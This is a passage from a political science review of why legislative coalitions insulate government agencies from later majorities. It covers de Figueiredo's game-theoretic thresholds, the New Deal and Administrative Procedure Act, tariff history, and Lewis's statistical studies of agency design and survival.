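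Those regularities are the theory's main evidence, but they are hard to interpret. Hawke suspects that an ingenious enough theorist could use the theory, like Moe's, to explain almost any arrangement. Such commitments can also fail. New Zealand reorganised its public service around merit appointment in 1912, but according to Hawke, its reforms of the late 1980s partly undid the devices that earlier legislators had used to insulate their decisions. Each majority wants to bind later majorities without being bound by earlier ones, and New Zealand's single-chamber parliament gives the current majority unusual freedom to undo earlier commitments.

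### Holding an agency to the original bargain

Officials can also undo a bargain without a change of government. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989), in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, compare the coalition to an employer who can't easily monitor an employee. One solution, which they call "fire alarms", is to let the law's beneficiaries monitor the agency and complain when it disobeys. But complaints achieve little unless legislators can reverse what the agency has done, and McCubbins and colleagues argue that legislators often can't.

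Their diagrams have two dimensions, but one is enough to show why. Suppose the House wants policy at 0, the Senate at 4 and the president at 10, and they agree on 5. If the agency implements 7 instead, the president is better off and will veto any attempt to restore 5. If the agency implements 12, all three want a correction, but the president will reject anything below 8 because it would be further from 10 than the agency's policy is. The new bargain will therefore fall between 8 and 10. The same veto points that make a statute hard to repeal also make it hard to reverse an agency's departure from it.

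McCubbins and colleagues find a similar pattern in American air pollution policy after *Sierra Club v. Ruckelshaus* (1972), in which a court required the EPA to prevent significant deterioration of air that was already clean. On their reading, the coalition behind the 1970 law hadn't anticipated this, and Congress could not restore the earlier policy. Senator Moss, who had supported a strong product safety regulator, represented Utah, where many protected parks would have come under the strictest limits. In 1976 he proposed that Congress pass no law on deterioration until a national commission had studied it. The Senate rejected the proposal 63 to 31. When Congress finally amended the 1970 law in 1977, it mostly changed the EPA's procedures.

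Because correcting an agency later is so difficult, a coalition has reason to constrain it in advance. One way is to decide who must supply the evidence the agency needs. American law required drug makers to prove a product safe before selling it, but required the government to prove a chemical dangerous before banning it. This put chemical companies in a stronger position than drug companies, even if both regulators cared equally about safety.

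Legislators can also constrain an agency by slowing it down. An agency that must announce a proposal, hear objections and assemble evidence can't surprise politicians with a finished decision, so the original supporters have time to organise before the new policy gains defenders.

McCubbins and colleagues use the term "stacking the deck" for procedures that favour the groups a coalition wanted to help. They expect a well-designed agency to run on "autopilot", adjusting to those groups' changing wishes without a new law. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, a study of Medicare (the American health programme mainly for older people), contradicts the first idea. It reports that, during a reform of doctors' fees, the agency responded more to physicians who expected cuts than to the reform's intended beneficiaries. A right to comment may therefore help whoever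 has most to lose, whichever side Congress meant to favour.

### When do the two accounts predict different agencies?

In *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act* (1999), the same three scholars, writing jointly as McNollgast, distinguish two dangers. Officials may pursue their own aims, or later politicians may pull the agency away from the original agreement. Horn's theory covers both but gives unusual weight to the second. The 1989 article concentrates on the first, though it also notes the danger that presidents can use their appointments to influence an agency.

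The accounts differ most clearly for a coalition that trusts the agency's staff but expects to lose the next election. Horn would predict secure terms, protected funding and few chances for politicians to intervene. If procedures served only to control officials, this coalition would need hardly any. A coalition that distrusted the staff but expected to stay in power would instead want a head it could dismiss, a yearly budget and regular reports to its own committees.

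It also matters who receives complaints. A fire alarm that alerts a legislative committee helps the founders while their allies run the committee, but after an election their opponents may run it and use the complaints to intervene. A coalition worried about losing power should prefer that complaints go to court, if it trusts the judges.

Most coalitions have both worries, and then, as with the Clean Air deadlines, a rule's text rarely reveals which one produced it. McNollgast's model makes the difficulty plain. The cost to an agency of making a rule is:

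*C* = *K*(*P*) + *f*(*d*, *P*)

*P* is the complexity of the required procedures, and *d* is the distance between the agency's rule and the coalition's agreement. *K* is a burden that complex procedures add to every decision, while *f* also grows with *d*. The equation is the same whether the agency's aims come from its staff or from a hostile president's appointee.

The New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's programme of economic regulation in the 1930s, may offer better evidence than Moe's three agencies because it shows how the same coalition acted before and after it feared losing power. While Democrats had large majorities and a sympathetic president, they created agencies with few required procedures and often limited court review. When Republicans and southern Democrats tried to impose stricter rules through the Walter–Logan bill, Roosevelt vetoed it. After his death in 1945, New Deal Democrats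 feared losing Congress in 1946, which they did, and the presidency in 1948. In 1946 they supported the Administrative Procedure Act, which set general rules for agency decisions and court review. McNollgast argues that they wanted to "hard wire" their policies before a Republican president could appoint people to reverse them.

The Democrats' change of position fits the insurance argument well, but the courts had changed along with the party's prospects. In Roosevelt's first two years, hostile courts issued more than 1,600 injunctions against New Deal laws. By 1946 he had appointed eight of the nine Supreme Court justices, so court review had become far less threatening to his party. Republicans also supported the Act, although it would restrain a Republican president too. McNollgast argues that they did so because it strengthened every member of Congress against the president, a motive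 unrelated to losing the next election.

### Do supporters look that far ahead?

Horn's argument depends on supporters noticing the risk of repeal and offering less because of it. Jacobs and Matthews (2013), in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, tested part of this idea by asking Americans about a reform of Social Security, the public pension programme. The reform would modestly raise taxes and trim benefits now to prevent larger tax rises and cuts later. Some respondents read that without the reform a crisis would come in five years, and others read that it would come in forty. Support was nearly 20 per cent higher in the five-year version.

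Jacobs and Matthews found little evidence that impatience explains that gap. The gap shrank when they told people that the reform would be easy to carry out, and the delay mattered only to respondents with little trust in government. This supports Horn's argument, since it suggests that people discount distant benefits because they doubt they will receive them. But some of that doubt is about whether the forecasts are accurate, and insulating an agency from politicians can't remove that part.

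A second set of experiments is less favourable to Horn. Jacobs and Matthews (2015), in *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods*, found that people were more willing to pay for public investments when a trust fund reserved the money for its stated purpose. Giving budget decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials did little to reassure them. Support for a fuel tax to repair roads was a third higher, though, when local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers would manage the work instead of Congress. The Corps is also unelected, so respondents may have cared more about whether they trusted a particular organisation than about how insulated it was from elections.

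British voters also seem willing to wait for large benefits. Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, asked 2,405 people to choose between pairs of policies that would save lives. They preferred earlier benefits, but cared more about how many lives were saved. Barnfield did not vary the chance that a later government would cancel the policy, so the result is evidence of patience rather than of the political foresight that Horn assumes.

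All these experiments surveyed ordinary citizens, but the constituents in Horn's theory include companies and associations that can pay lawyers to study a bill. These groups have more reason than most citizens to examine an agency's design and are better able to judge it. If they reward insulation and most voters don't, Horn's theory should work best for laws that benefit a few organised interests. Legislators who create an independent agency for the general public may get little extra support for making it last.

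## When is insulation worth its price?

Moe and Horn explain why a coalition would give something up to protect its agency, but neither works out how much. De Figueiredo does, using two repeated games in which rival groups, A and B, compete for power indefinitely. Four numbers describe the contest:

- γ (gamma) is the chance that A holds power in any given period. B's chance is 1 − γ.
- δ (delta) is the weight both sides put on the future. If δ is 0.9, a benefit next period is worth 90 per cent of the same benefit now, and a benefit of 1 in every period for ever is worth 10 today.
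- β (beta) is what each side gets in a period when both sides' programmes stand. A programme that stands alone is worth 1 to the side that made it and nothing to the other.
- α (alpha) is the share of a programme's value that remains after insulation. If α is 0.7, insulation costs 30 per cent of the value.

### Two meanings of uncertainty

Moe claims that political uncertainty leads groups to insulate their agencies, and he usually uses "uncertainty" to mean a group's risk of losing power. De Figueiredo uses it to mean how even the contest is, so uncertainty is greatest when γ is 0.5 and falls as either side becomes the favourite.

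Japan shows how Moe's and de Figueiredo's senses of uncertainty differ. The Liberal Democrats governed without a break from 1955 until the early 1990s. They ran little risk of losing power, while an opposition party that won an election would have had good reason to expect to lose the next one. Uncertainty in Moe's sense was therefore low for the Liberal Democrats and high for the opposition. In de Figueiredo's sense it was low for both, because everyone could guess who would win.

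De Figueiredo concludes that one-sided contests are the most likely to produce insulation. Much of the apparent disagreement with Moe is about the meaning of "uncertainty". De Figueiredo acknowledges in a footnote that if it means a falling chance of winning, the games confirm Moe's intuition. The two still disagree about what strong groups do, and about whether evenly matched rivals can manage without insulation.

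### A truce without protection

In the first game, which de Figueiredo calls the reciprocity game, neither side can insulate its programme, much as in a parliamentary system where repeal is easy. The side in power enacts its own programme and can either overturn or keep any programme the other side has already enacted.

Suppose A takes office and finds B's programme in place. If A spares it, and B returns the favour from then on, A gets β in every period, which is worth β / (1 − δ) today. If A overturns it, A gets the full 1 this period, but B stops cooperating for good. From then on each side destroys the other's programme whenever it can, so A gets 1 when it governs and nothing when it doesn't. That is worth:

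1 + δγ / (1 − δ)

A does better by sparing B's programme if β is greater than 1 − δ + δγ. The same reasoning, using B's chance of power, gives B a threshold of 1 − δγ. A truce needs both sides, so β must exceed the larger threshold.

When δ is 0.9 and the contest is even, the bar is 0.55 for both sides. If A's chance of power rises to 80 per cent, A's bar rises to 0.82 and B's falls to 0.28. B's willingness isn't enough, because A can refuse. A keeps its programme in four periods out of five even without a truce, so it has little to fear from B's revenge. A more even contest makes the stronger side, whose consent is harder to get, more vulnerable.

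Unpredictable elections don't in themselves help sustain the truce. If the two sides took turns in office, the bar would be 1 / (1 + δ), or about 0.53, slightly lower than in an even contest decided by chance. Under strict alternation, punishment for breaking the truce always begins in the next period, whereas with random elections the side that broke it may stay in office for several more periods first.

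Even so, a truce can work only if β is above one half, whatever the odds. If sparing a programme merely divides a fixed benefit between the two sides, neither has enough to gain. De Figueiredo suggests several reasons why β might be higher. Policies may work better when they don't keep changing, and groups may dislike the risk of getting nothing. Groups may also care about different things, as when legislators value projects in their own districts more than they mind paying for projects elsewhere.

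Many disputes are more direct than that. Business may want less regulation, for example, while unions want more. De Figueiredo therefore also considers a single policy scale on which each side's loss is the square of its distance from its preferred policy. If A's ideal is 0, B's is 100, δ is 0.9, and each side is equally likely to hold power, both prefer any lasting compromise between about 33 and 67 to endless reversals. If A instead has an 80 per cent chance of power, the range is about 15 to 42.

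In this version, the range of acceptable compromises narrows and moves towards A as A's chance of power rises, but it doesn't vanish until that chance is above 99 per cent. In the simpler game, a strong A refuses the truce because β gives both sides the same payoff. If the sides can bargain over the terms, B can offer A a better deal, so an uneven contest is less of an obstacle than it appears from the 0.82 figure.

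Veto points make truces harder to sustain. In another extension, policy changes only when one side controls all of several institutions, so a side that breaks the truce keeps its gains through any period of divided government. For three institutions with independent elections, the threshold for a truce under de Figueiredo's formula is about 0.65 when the odds are even and 0.99 when A has an 80 per cent chance of winning each one. But a party that wins the presidency often wins Congress too, so these figures overstate the effect.

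### What a weak group will pay

The only change in the second game is that each side may insulate its programme the first time it takes office. An insulated programme survives whatever the other side does, but it is worth only α times as much, even while its founders are in power.

Suppose B has not insulated its programme, and each side overturns whatever it can. If A doesn't insulate either, its expected payoff is 1 + δγ / (1 − δ), as before. If A insulates, it gets α in each period when it governs. When B governs, both programmes stand and A gets αβ. The total is:

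α × [1 + δ(γ + β(1 − γ)) / (1 − δ)]

Setting the two totals equal shows that A should insulate if:

α > (1 − δ + δγ) / (1 − δ + δγ + δβ(1 − γ))

The last term in the denominator represents what protection adds, which is A's programme operating while B is in office. This term is large when A expects to be in opposition most of the time.

Take δ as 0.9 and β as 0.6. A group with a 20 per cent chance of power can expect 2.8 from an unprotected programme. If insulation cost nothing, it could expect 7.12 from a protected one. It should therefore insulate if the programme keeps more than 2.8 / 7.12, or 39 per cent, of its value. The other rows follow in the same way:

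| A's chance of power | β needed for a truce | α needed for A to insulate | Most that A would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.39 | 61% |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 80% | 0.82 | 0.88 | 12% |

The weak group would give up five times as much of its programme as the strong one. That fits the consumer groups of 1972, which accepted a very clumsy safety commission, but it doesn't show that winners generally burden their agencies. A group that usually wins should accept such a burden only if it is light.

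If B has already insulated, A's threshold for insulating falls to 1 − δ + δγ (Powell 2004, *The Inefficient Use of Power*), which is 0.28 for the weak group and 0.82 for the strong one. B's programme will stay in place even when A holds office, so A's time in office is worth less and A loses less by insulating. When the odds are even, both sides face the same thresholds and tend to make the same choice. De Figueiredo accordingly finds that a closer contest makes it more likely that both sides insulate or neither does.

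De Figueiredo concludes that weak groups' agencies will perform worse than those of the usual winners, because insulation hampers only the weak groups' programmes. This may seem to confirm that weak groups are bad at governing. De Figueiredo also reasons that the usual winners create most agencies, so fear of losing power can't explain most bureaucratic inefficiency. That conclusion depends on groups creating agencies at a steady rate over time, which the burst of American regulators founded around 1970 gives good reason to doubt.

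Insulation leaves both sides worse off than a lasting truce would. Suppose A has a 20 per cent chance of power and insulation would halve the value of its programme. When A takes office and finds B's programme in place, insulating is worth 3.56 to A and leaves B with 4.32, whereas a truce would be worth 6 to each. But if A left its programme unprotected, B could overturn it on returning to office and expect 8.2, more than it would get from the truce. A knows this, so it insulates.

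Powell finds the same commitment problem in models of coups, civil wars and preventive wars. In each, one side is strong now but expects to weaken. Its rival would make concessions to stop it from using its strength, but those concessions would have to continue after the rival had recovered and no longer needed to make them. The stronger side therefore takes what it can now, even though doing so destroys part of what they are fighting over. Powell shows that some of this waste is unavoidable if the expected shift in power is larger than the gain available from an agreement.

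### If protection may fail

Insulation never fails in de Figueiredo's second game. According to a footnote, protection that lasts a fixed number of periods leads to similar results, but the game does not model protection that an opponent may break at any time. The American trade commissioners had protection of this kind, and an opponent broke it.

A simple extension, which is not de Figueiredo's, allows for this. Let *q*, which stood for the risk of losing power in the earlier insurance formula, now be the chance that protection holds in each period of opposition rule. Protection helps A only in those periods, so *q* multiplies the last term of the denominator:

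α > (1 − δ + δγ) / (1 − δ + δγ + *q*δβ(1 − γ))

If *q* is one half, the threshold for the group with a 20 per cent chance of power rises from 0.39 to 0.56, so the most it should give up falls from 61 to 44 per cent. For a group with an 80 per cent chance, the most it should give up falls from 12 to 6 per cent. If *q* is zero, the threshold is 1 and no group should give up anything.

This formula treats each failure as temporary, so A gets its programme back, still insulated, when it returns to office. A court ruling against removal protection does more lasting damage. Suppose the first failure ends the protection for good, and A then has an ordinary programme at full value when it governs and none when it doesn't. With *q* again at one half, the weak group's threshold is about 0.75, so it should give up no more than a quarter of the programme's value.

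A founder could easily overestimate *q*. An agency may keep its protections for decades because nobody has seriously tried to remove them, so a long period without a challenge is little evidence that they would hold against an opponent who did try.

### Radio and tariffs

De Figueiredo offers two historical cases as illustrations, not as tests. The first is American radio, where an agency's founders had little to fear from their opponents. The number of broadcast stations grew from none at the start of 1919 to 564 by 1922. Court rulings in 1923 and 1926 left the Commerce Department unable to refuse licences or make rules, and stations interfered with one another's signals. Broadcasters, listeners and religious groups wanted the government to intervene. Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, said that "the whole industry and country is earnestly praying for more regulation".

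Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which created the Federal Radio Commission and gave it few instructions beyond acting in the public interest. According to de Figueiredo, individual commissioners controlled licensing in five regional zones. This was quicker than having the whole commission decide, but it let one hostile appointee do more damage. In 1934 Congress moved the work to a new Federal Communications Commission, which kept most of its predecessor's freedom and could suspend licences as well as revoke them. Congress rejected requests for broader court review from some broadcasters who had lost their licences.

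De Figueiredo attributes these procedures, much lighter than the product safety commission's, to the industry's confidence that it would stay influential. But legislators may also have left the details open because radio was changing too fast for them to write good rules in advance. The Supreme Court gave much the same reason in 1943, when it upheld the FCC's broad powers over a "new and dynamic" field. The New Deal majority that passed the 1934 Act was also giving other agencies wide freedom, so the Act's light procedures may reflect the Democrats' confidence more than the broadcasters'.

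The second case has a dominant party and a weak one. Of the thirty Congresses between 1871 and 1931, Republicans controlled both chambers in eighteen, Democrats in five, and neither party in seven. Republicans wanted high tariffs to protect industry, Democrats wanted lower ones, and neither left the other's policy in place. Republicans raised tariffs in 1890, Democrats cut them in 1894, and Republicans raised them again in 1897. Democrats made another cut in 1913, which Republicans reversed in 1922. This is the pattern the reciprocity game predicts for an uneven contest, except that the Republican tariff of 1909 lowered rates slightly.

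In 1934 the Democrats passed the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act, which let the president negotiate with other countries and change American duties by up to half in return for concessions. De Figueiredo treats this as insulation by the weaker side. On this reading, the Democrats gave up some of Congress's control because they expected any president, even a Republican, to favour lower tariffs than a Republican Congress would. The Republicans had never insulated their own tariffs, since they could count on returning to power to restore them.

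Hiscox (1999), in *The Magic Bullet?*, gives strong reasons to doubt that the Act protected anything in this sense. The president's authority expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, so supporters had to keep assembling votes, whereas a normal statute survives until opponents repeal it. Supporters managed this at first because they kept winning elections. House Republicans voted 146 to 5 against renewal in 1940, and the party's 1936 and 1940 platforms promised to repeal the Act.

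Republicans won Congress in 1946 and could have kept that promise. Instead they renewed the authority in 1948, for one year and with a new rule against tariff cuts that threatened to seriously injure American industries. Hiscox attributes the renewal to the Second World War, which had wrecked foreign manufacturers and left American ones with booming exports and few competitors at home. The parties' voters were also changing, so fewer Republicans represented industries that needed tariffs.

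The presidency was also an odd place for Democrats to look for safety. Republican presidents had campaigned for high tariffs for generations. Woodrow Wilson had set up a Tariff Commission in 1916 to give technical advice, but Warren Harding appointed protectionists to lead it. In 1932, two years before the supposed insulation, Democrats in Congress voted to strip the president of the power to act on the commission's findings, but Hoover vetoed the bill. Nzelibe (2016), in *The Illusion of the Free Trade Constitution*, likewise disputes the common belief that presidents resist protectionism because they answer to the whole country.

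De Figueiredo's reading relies on *The Institutional Roots of American Trade Policy* (1997), by Michael Bailey, Judith Goldstein and Weingast, but their main explanation is that the Act tied American tariff cuts to cuts abroad. If Congress raised tariffs again, other countries would do the same, and American exporters would lose their new markets. As exports grew, more companies had a reason to defend the agreements. Hiscox accepts that this gave Democrats a good reason to try the scheme, but he doubts that it explains why the scheme survived, because industries that faced imports kept fighting and often won quotas.

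Tariffs also fell less than the usual statistics suggest. In the 1940s, about two-thirds of dutiable imports were subject to a fixed duty per item or per ton, which shrinks as a percentage of the price when prices rise. Hiscox cites Douglas Irwin's estimate that rising import prices caused over three-quarters of the measured decline between 1934 and 1967, and policy changes caused the rest.

Later presidents have shown that either side can use a power moved away from Congress. Congress has kept giving presidents authority over tariffs, and Donald Trump has used such powers in his second term to raise them. The new tariffs cost the average family more than $1,200 a year, according to *Trade Under Blockade*, a study by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns for free markets.

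The tariff case therefore fits the reciprocity game better than the insulation game. The decades of reversals are consistent with a contest between unevenly matched parties. After 1946, when control of Congress changed hands more often, majorities of both parties usually voted to renew the president's authority, which looks like the truce de Figueiredo predicts between closer rivals. Hiscox, however, explains the same votes by what exporters and manufacturers wanted, without any truce.

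### How far do the results depend on the assumptions?

Each side in the second game gets only one chance to insulate, in its first period in office. De Figueiredo uses this rule to represent how rarely a group can pass a major statute. If groups had further chances, they could try a truce first and insulate only after a betrayal. A strong group could take that risk. A group with a 20 per cent chance of power would wait five periods on average to govern again and would be without its programme in the meantime, so it would still have good reason to insulate at once. Relaxing the rule would probably widen the gap between weak and strong groups in how readily they insulate.

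The assumption that the odds never change is more troublesome. A Democrat in 1934 who judged the party's prospects by the previous sixty years would have put its chance of controlling Congress at about one in six. On the figures above, that would justify giving up more than half of a programme's value to insulate it. But the party won the next six congressional elections, so it would have given up that value for protection it didn't need for over a decade. Founders have to guess γ, and their guess is likely to be worst just after a landslide, when nobody knows whether voters have changed their minds for one election or for a generation.

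Winners in both games also enact their whole programme every time. Buisseret and Bernhardt, in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, drop that assumption and let whoever controls the agenda choose how far to move policy, knowing that today's agreement becomes the starting point for the next negotiation. They find that an agenda-setter sometimes takes less than it could get now. This happens when the people who will later propose and veto changes are likely to agree with one another, whether for reform or against it. So besides insulating a programme or leaving it exposed, a coalition may have the option of starting with a smaller one.

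De Figueiredo assumes that each side knows the odds, the payoffs and everything the other has done. That is reasonable for tariffs, since anyone can read the new rates, but less so for agencies. A new government can weaken an agency by leaving posts empty or asking for more studies, and plausibly deny that it means any harm. The other side must then either tolerate this, which invites more of it, or retaliate and risk ending a truce over a misunderstanding. The bar of 0.55 for an even contest is therefore probably too low for most agencies.

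The model also assumes the harshest possible punishment, in which one breach ends cooperation for ever. De Figueiredo shows that under milder punishments a truce is harder to sustain, but still easier for evenly matched rivals than for unevenly matched ones. If both sides overturn each other's programmes for only three periods and then resume cooperating, the threshold is about 0.65 at even odds and 0.86 when one side has an 80 per cent chance of power.

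Finally, the games often have more than one equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that neither side would abandon alone. A high β makes a truce possible but doesn't guarantee one, because if A expects B to destroy its programme regardless, A does best to destroy B's. A's threshold for insulating depends on which outcome it expects. With even odds and β at 0.6, the threshold is 0.67 if A expects endless reversals. If A takes office with B's programme already in place and expects a truce, an unprotected programme is worth 6 instead of 5.5, and the threshold rises to 0.73. If insulation would leave 70 per cent of the programme's value, A should therefore insulate only if it expects reversals, even though the electoral odds are the same in both cases.

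## Are agencies insulated when the theory says, and do they last longer?

De Figueiredo derived his thresholds from a game with assumed payoffs, but two predictions of the insurance argument can be tested on real agencies. Coalitions should protect an agency more heavily when they have more to fear from whoever will control it later, and protected agencies should outlive unprotected ones. Political scientists have tested both predictions on American agencies. The evidence that protected agencies last longer is better than the evidence about why they were protected.

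### Divided government and large majorities

The best-known test of when Congress insulates agencies is David Lewis's 2003 book *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design*, which covers American agencies created between 1946 and 1997. Lewis looked at how far each agency was placed from the president and whether it had any of four other insulating features, such as fixed terms or a multi-member board. He expected members of Congress to want more insulation when they disagreed with the president, but to get it only when they could agree among themselves.

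Lewis could not observe either condition directly, so he used proxies. He used divided government, in which the president's party does not control both chambers, as a proxy for disagreement. He used the size of the House majority as a proxy for Congress's ability to agree, and the president's approval rating as a proxy for the president's chance of staying in office.

Divided government made insulation more likely only when the opposition's majority was large, usually between 57 and 63 per cent of House seats. Only about a fifth of the cases had majorities that big, and with smaller ones the estimated effect was zero or negative. The book presented these estimates without their uncertainty, which Lewis later added in *Disentangling Whether Divided Government Increases the Probability of Insulation in Agency Design*. For four of the five measures of insulation, he could not rule out that divided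 government had no effect.

Lewis was replying to the legal scholars Corrigan and Revesz, who had studied 68 agencies created by statute between 1887 and 2015. They found a statistically significant effect of divided government in only one of thirteen estimations. Lewis objects that they misread their own model, in which the effect depends on the size of the majority. The coefficient they examined gives the effect of divided government when the majorities hold no seats. At realistic majority sizes, their estimates support him. Under divided government, a rise in the Senate majority from 50 to 60 per cent adds between 25 and 36 percentage points to the chance that a new agency has a given insulating feature, compared with an average chance of about 33 per cent.

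Lewis also criticises their sample because it includes only agencies that still existed in 2015 and leaves out bureaus inside larger departments, such as the Federal Bureau of Investigation. As a result, 53 of the 68 agencies have some insulation, although executive departments employ about 90 per cent of federal staff. If insulated agencies live longer, a list of survivors will contain too many of them, whatever the politics when they were created. Some founding dates are also wrong, which can match an agency with the wrong Congress. For example, the data list the Social Security Administration, a product of the New Deal, as created in 1995.

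Still, the critics were right that Lewis's book treated fixed terms as if they included removal protection and never tested that protection separately. Lewis accepts this.

Even a firm result would only partly support the insurance argument, because a Congress that faces a hostile president has reason to insulate an agency today, whether or not its majority expects to lose the next election. The need for a large majority also makes de Figueiredo's prediction hard to test. In his game, the weakest groups are the most eager to insulate agencies, but weak groups seldom have the votes to design one. The agencies that Congress did create reflect both a wish for protection and the power to obtain it, so researchers can't measure the two separately by studying only those agencies.

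### Passing power down before a handover

Appointees can insulate a decision without help from Congress by giving it to career officials, whom a new president can't easily dismiss. At the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, the commissioner gave career staff in thirty-three positions the power to approve new drugs.

In *Strategic Subdelegation*, Feinstein and Nou collected 1,596 such transfers that agencies published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, between 1979 and 2019. They counted only transfers that let a civil servant decide without approval from above. To measure how far agency heads disagreed with their staff, they used campaign donation records, which can be used to place donors on a left–right scale according to whom they support.

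Appointees delegated more power when their staff shared their politics. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of political disagreement is associated with about 1.5 fewer transfers of power a year, which is a large difference given that the average agency makes about one. But appointees didn't need foresight to act this way, since most people would rather delegate to someone who agrees with them.

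The insurance argument's more distinctive prediction is that transfers should increase just before the other party takes over the White House. Feinstein and Nou estimated the effect of a president's last three months in twenty-four versions of their model. The effect was positive in all of them, but it was significant at the 5 per cent level in only ten, and in none of the simplest linear versions. They call this evidence "mixed". The comparison with re-elected presidents fits the argument better. In the final months of their first terms, when appointees could expect four more years in charge, most versions of the model show fewer transfers than usual.

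The transfers seem to last. The average agency revoked 0.007 transfers a year, or about one every 140 years. An agency must generally follow its own published rules until it changes them, and new appointees may not know which powers their predecessors transferred. Luis Aguilar, a former member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told new colleagues that staff could act under more than 376 rules, and warned them that they might first read about a "Commission action" in a newspaper.

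Revocations may also be rare because few appointees tried them. In 2020 the health secretary, Alex Azar, used a single memorandum to take back the FDA staff's power to sign new rules. The next administration reversed his decision.

The donation records cover only a small minority of civil servants, and many transfers never appear in the Register. Political agreement can't explain all the recorded transfers. Their yearly number was higher during Donald Trump's first term than in any year under Barack Obama, although Trump's advisers were openly hostile to the civil service.

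### Expertise, blame and imitation

Politicians may give up control because specialists know more than they do. Feinstein and Nou cite *Delegating Powers*, a 1999 book by David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, which found that Congress delegates more on complex subjects. Real authority also gives officials a reason to become experts, since few people will spend years mastering a subject if their superiors can ignore what they learn. A commission founded for this reason might have long terms and professional members, like one founded as insurance.

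Epstein and O'Halloran also found that Congress tends to delegate to executive agencies when one party controls both branches. This fits Lewis's account, in which legislators who trust the president have less need for insulation. It also fits the expertise account, because legislators who delegate to gain expertise would still prefer experts who share their aims.

Politicians who only want to avoid blame, by contrast, have no reason to care whether the agency agrees with them. They might even prefer one that doesn't, because they could then attack its unpopular decisions. The appointees in Feinstein and Nou's data favoured like-minded staff, which counts against blame avoidance as a motive, at least inside agencies. Members of Congress face voters directly and may behave differently.

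Timing is a better way to separate the insurance explanation from the expertise explanation, because civil servants don't suddenly become more expert in the three months before an inauguration. But the evidence on timing is the weakest part of Feinstein and Nou's results.

Imitation is easier to see across countries than within one. Fabrizio Gilardi's *Delegation in the Regulatory State* (2008) compares the formal independence of regulators in seventeen European countries and seven sectors. Consistent with the insurance argument, Gilardi found that governments were more willing to delegate when they needed to make their commitments credible and when they wanted to constrain their successors.

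Gilardi also found less delegation where political institutions already made policy hard to change. Veto points seem to make insulation more reliable, as Moe argues, but also to protect ordinary policies, so a government has less need for an independent agency. Some governments also copied others. As independent regulators became normal in Europe, having one helped a government's decisions look legitimate. A government that copies its neighbour's regulator may adopt the protections without worrying much about the next election.

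### Why doesn't the next majority repeal the protection?

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) reports that 251 of 426 American agencies founded between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the close of 1997. That is 59 per cent, although the article's text gives 62. Scholars had long believed that American agencies almost never ended. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman reported that only 27 of the 421 federal organisations he studied had done so. But his lists contained only bodies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so they missed any agency founded after 1923 and closed before 1973. Lewis avoided this problem by tracking agencies from their creation.

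Changes of party were among the main causes of termination. An agency's yearly risk of termination was about 67 per cent higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when it was created. Unified government roughly doubled the risk, because agreement between the president and Congress makes it easier to close an agency. A new House majority made little difference on its own.

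Agencies were most likely to be closed after party control had completely reversed. Lewis's coefficients imply that an agency founded while one party controlled both Congress and the presidency faces a yearly risk of closure about 2.8 times as high when the other party controls both as when the founding party does. A hostile Congress is sometimes enough to close an agency. In 1995 the new Republican majority, elected in 1994, closed the Bureau of Mines and the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, although a Democrat was still president.

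These findings raise a problem for the insurance argument, because the election a coalition fears losing when it insulates an agency may also give its opponents the power to remove the insulation. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, makes this objection to Moe and to McCubbins and colleagues: "If new legislation can be passed, then all attempts at insulating are useless."

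He gives the familiar reason that repeal is difficult, especially in a system with many veto points, but adds that Congress often doesn't want repeal. Most of the features he studied limit the president more than they limit Congress. An agency protected from the president should therefore stay closer to the views of the median member of Congress.

Suppose the median member of Congress is at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and presidents alternate between 20 and 80. Closing an agency takes so much effort that Congress will tolerate any policy within 25 points of the median member's position. An agency that follows the president is always 30 points away and therefore at risk, while one that stays at 50 is safe even if the median member moves to 40 or 60.

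The argument also holds when the agency is insulated from Congress. The agency then keeps roughly the policy its founders chose, and Lewis shows that the views of the median member of Congress change much more slowly than those of successive presidents.

This helps Moe's winners less than it first appears, because it protects agencies near the political centre. If a coalition far from the centre creates an agency that keeps to its original purpose, a later Congress will have good reason to close it. If the agency moves towards the centre, it may survive, but its founders lose some of what they wanted to protect.

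Harry Truman's view of insulation changed after he became president. As a senator in the 1930s, he wanted the independent Interstate Commerce Commission, rather than a cabinet department, to regulate the waterways. "Transportation should be no political football," he said. As president in the 1940s, he complained about the fragmented transport policy he had helped to create, and came to support a single department that he could direct.

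### How much longer do protected agencies last?

Lewis tested his answer on 423 agencies founded between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 250 of them (59 per cent) had ended. The median duration was ten years and the mean was 14.5, but surviving agencies are counted only up to that date, so full lifetimes would be longer.

Lewis's main model estimates the natural logarithm of an agency's lifetime, so raising *e* to the power of a coefficient gives the multiple by which a feature changes expected life. The coefficient for creation by statute is 0.49, so an agency created by statute should last about 1.6 times (*e*^0.49) as long as a similar one created by executive action. The table converts the other coefficients in the same way, with 95 per cent ranges calculated from his standard errors.

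| Feature | Multiple of expected life | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 1.6 | 1.1 to 2.3 |
| Exempt from normal White House budget review | 4.1 | 1.5 to 11 |
| Party-balance rule | 3.2 | 1.1 to 9.4 |
| Fixed terms | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |
| Excluded from presidential reorganisation plans | 11.6 | 2.6 to 52 |
| Led by a board or commission | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Regulates | 2.6 | 1.4 to 4.7 |

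Of the features that protect agencies, creation by statute has the most precisely estimated effect. Lewis's simulations suggest that it raises the chance of surviving fifteen years by 0.10 to 0.15, and fifty years by 0.2 to 0.3. The fifty-year figure looks too high, because given the coefficient and the spread of lifetimes in the main model, creation by statute alone can't change the chance of reaching any age by more than about 0.14. But the 2002 study supports a substantial effect, since it found that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action, after allowing for changes of party.

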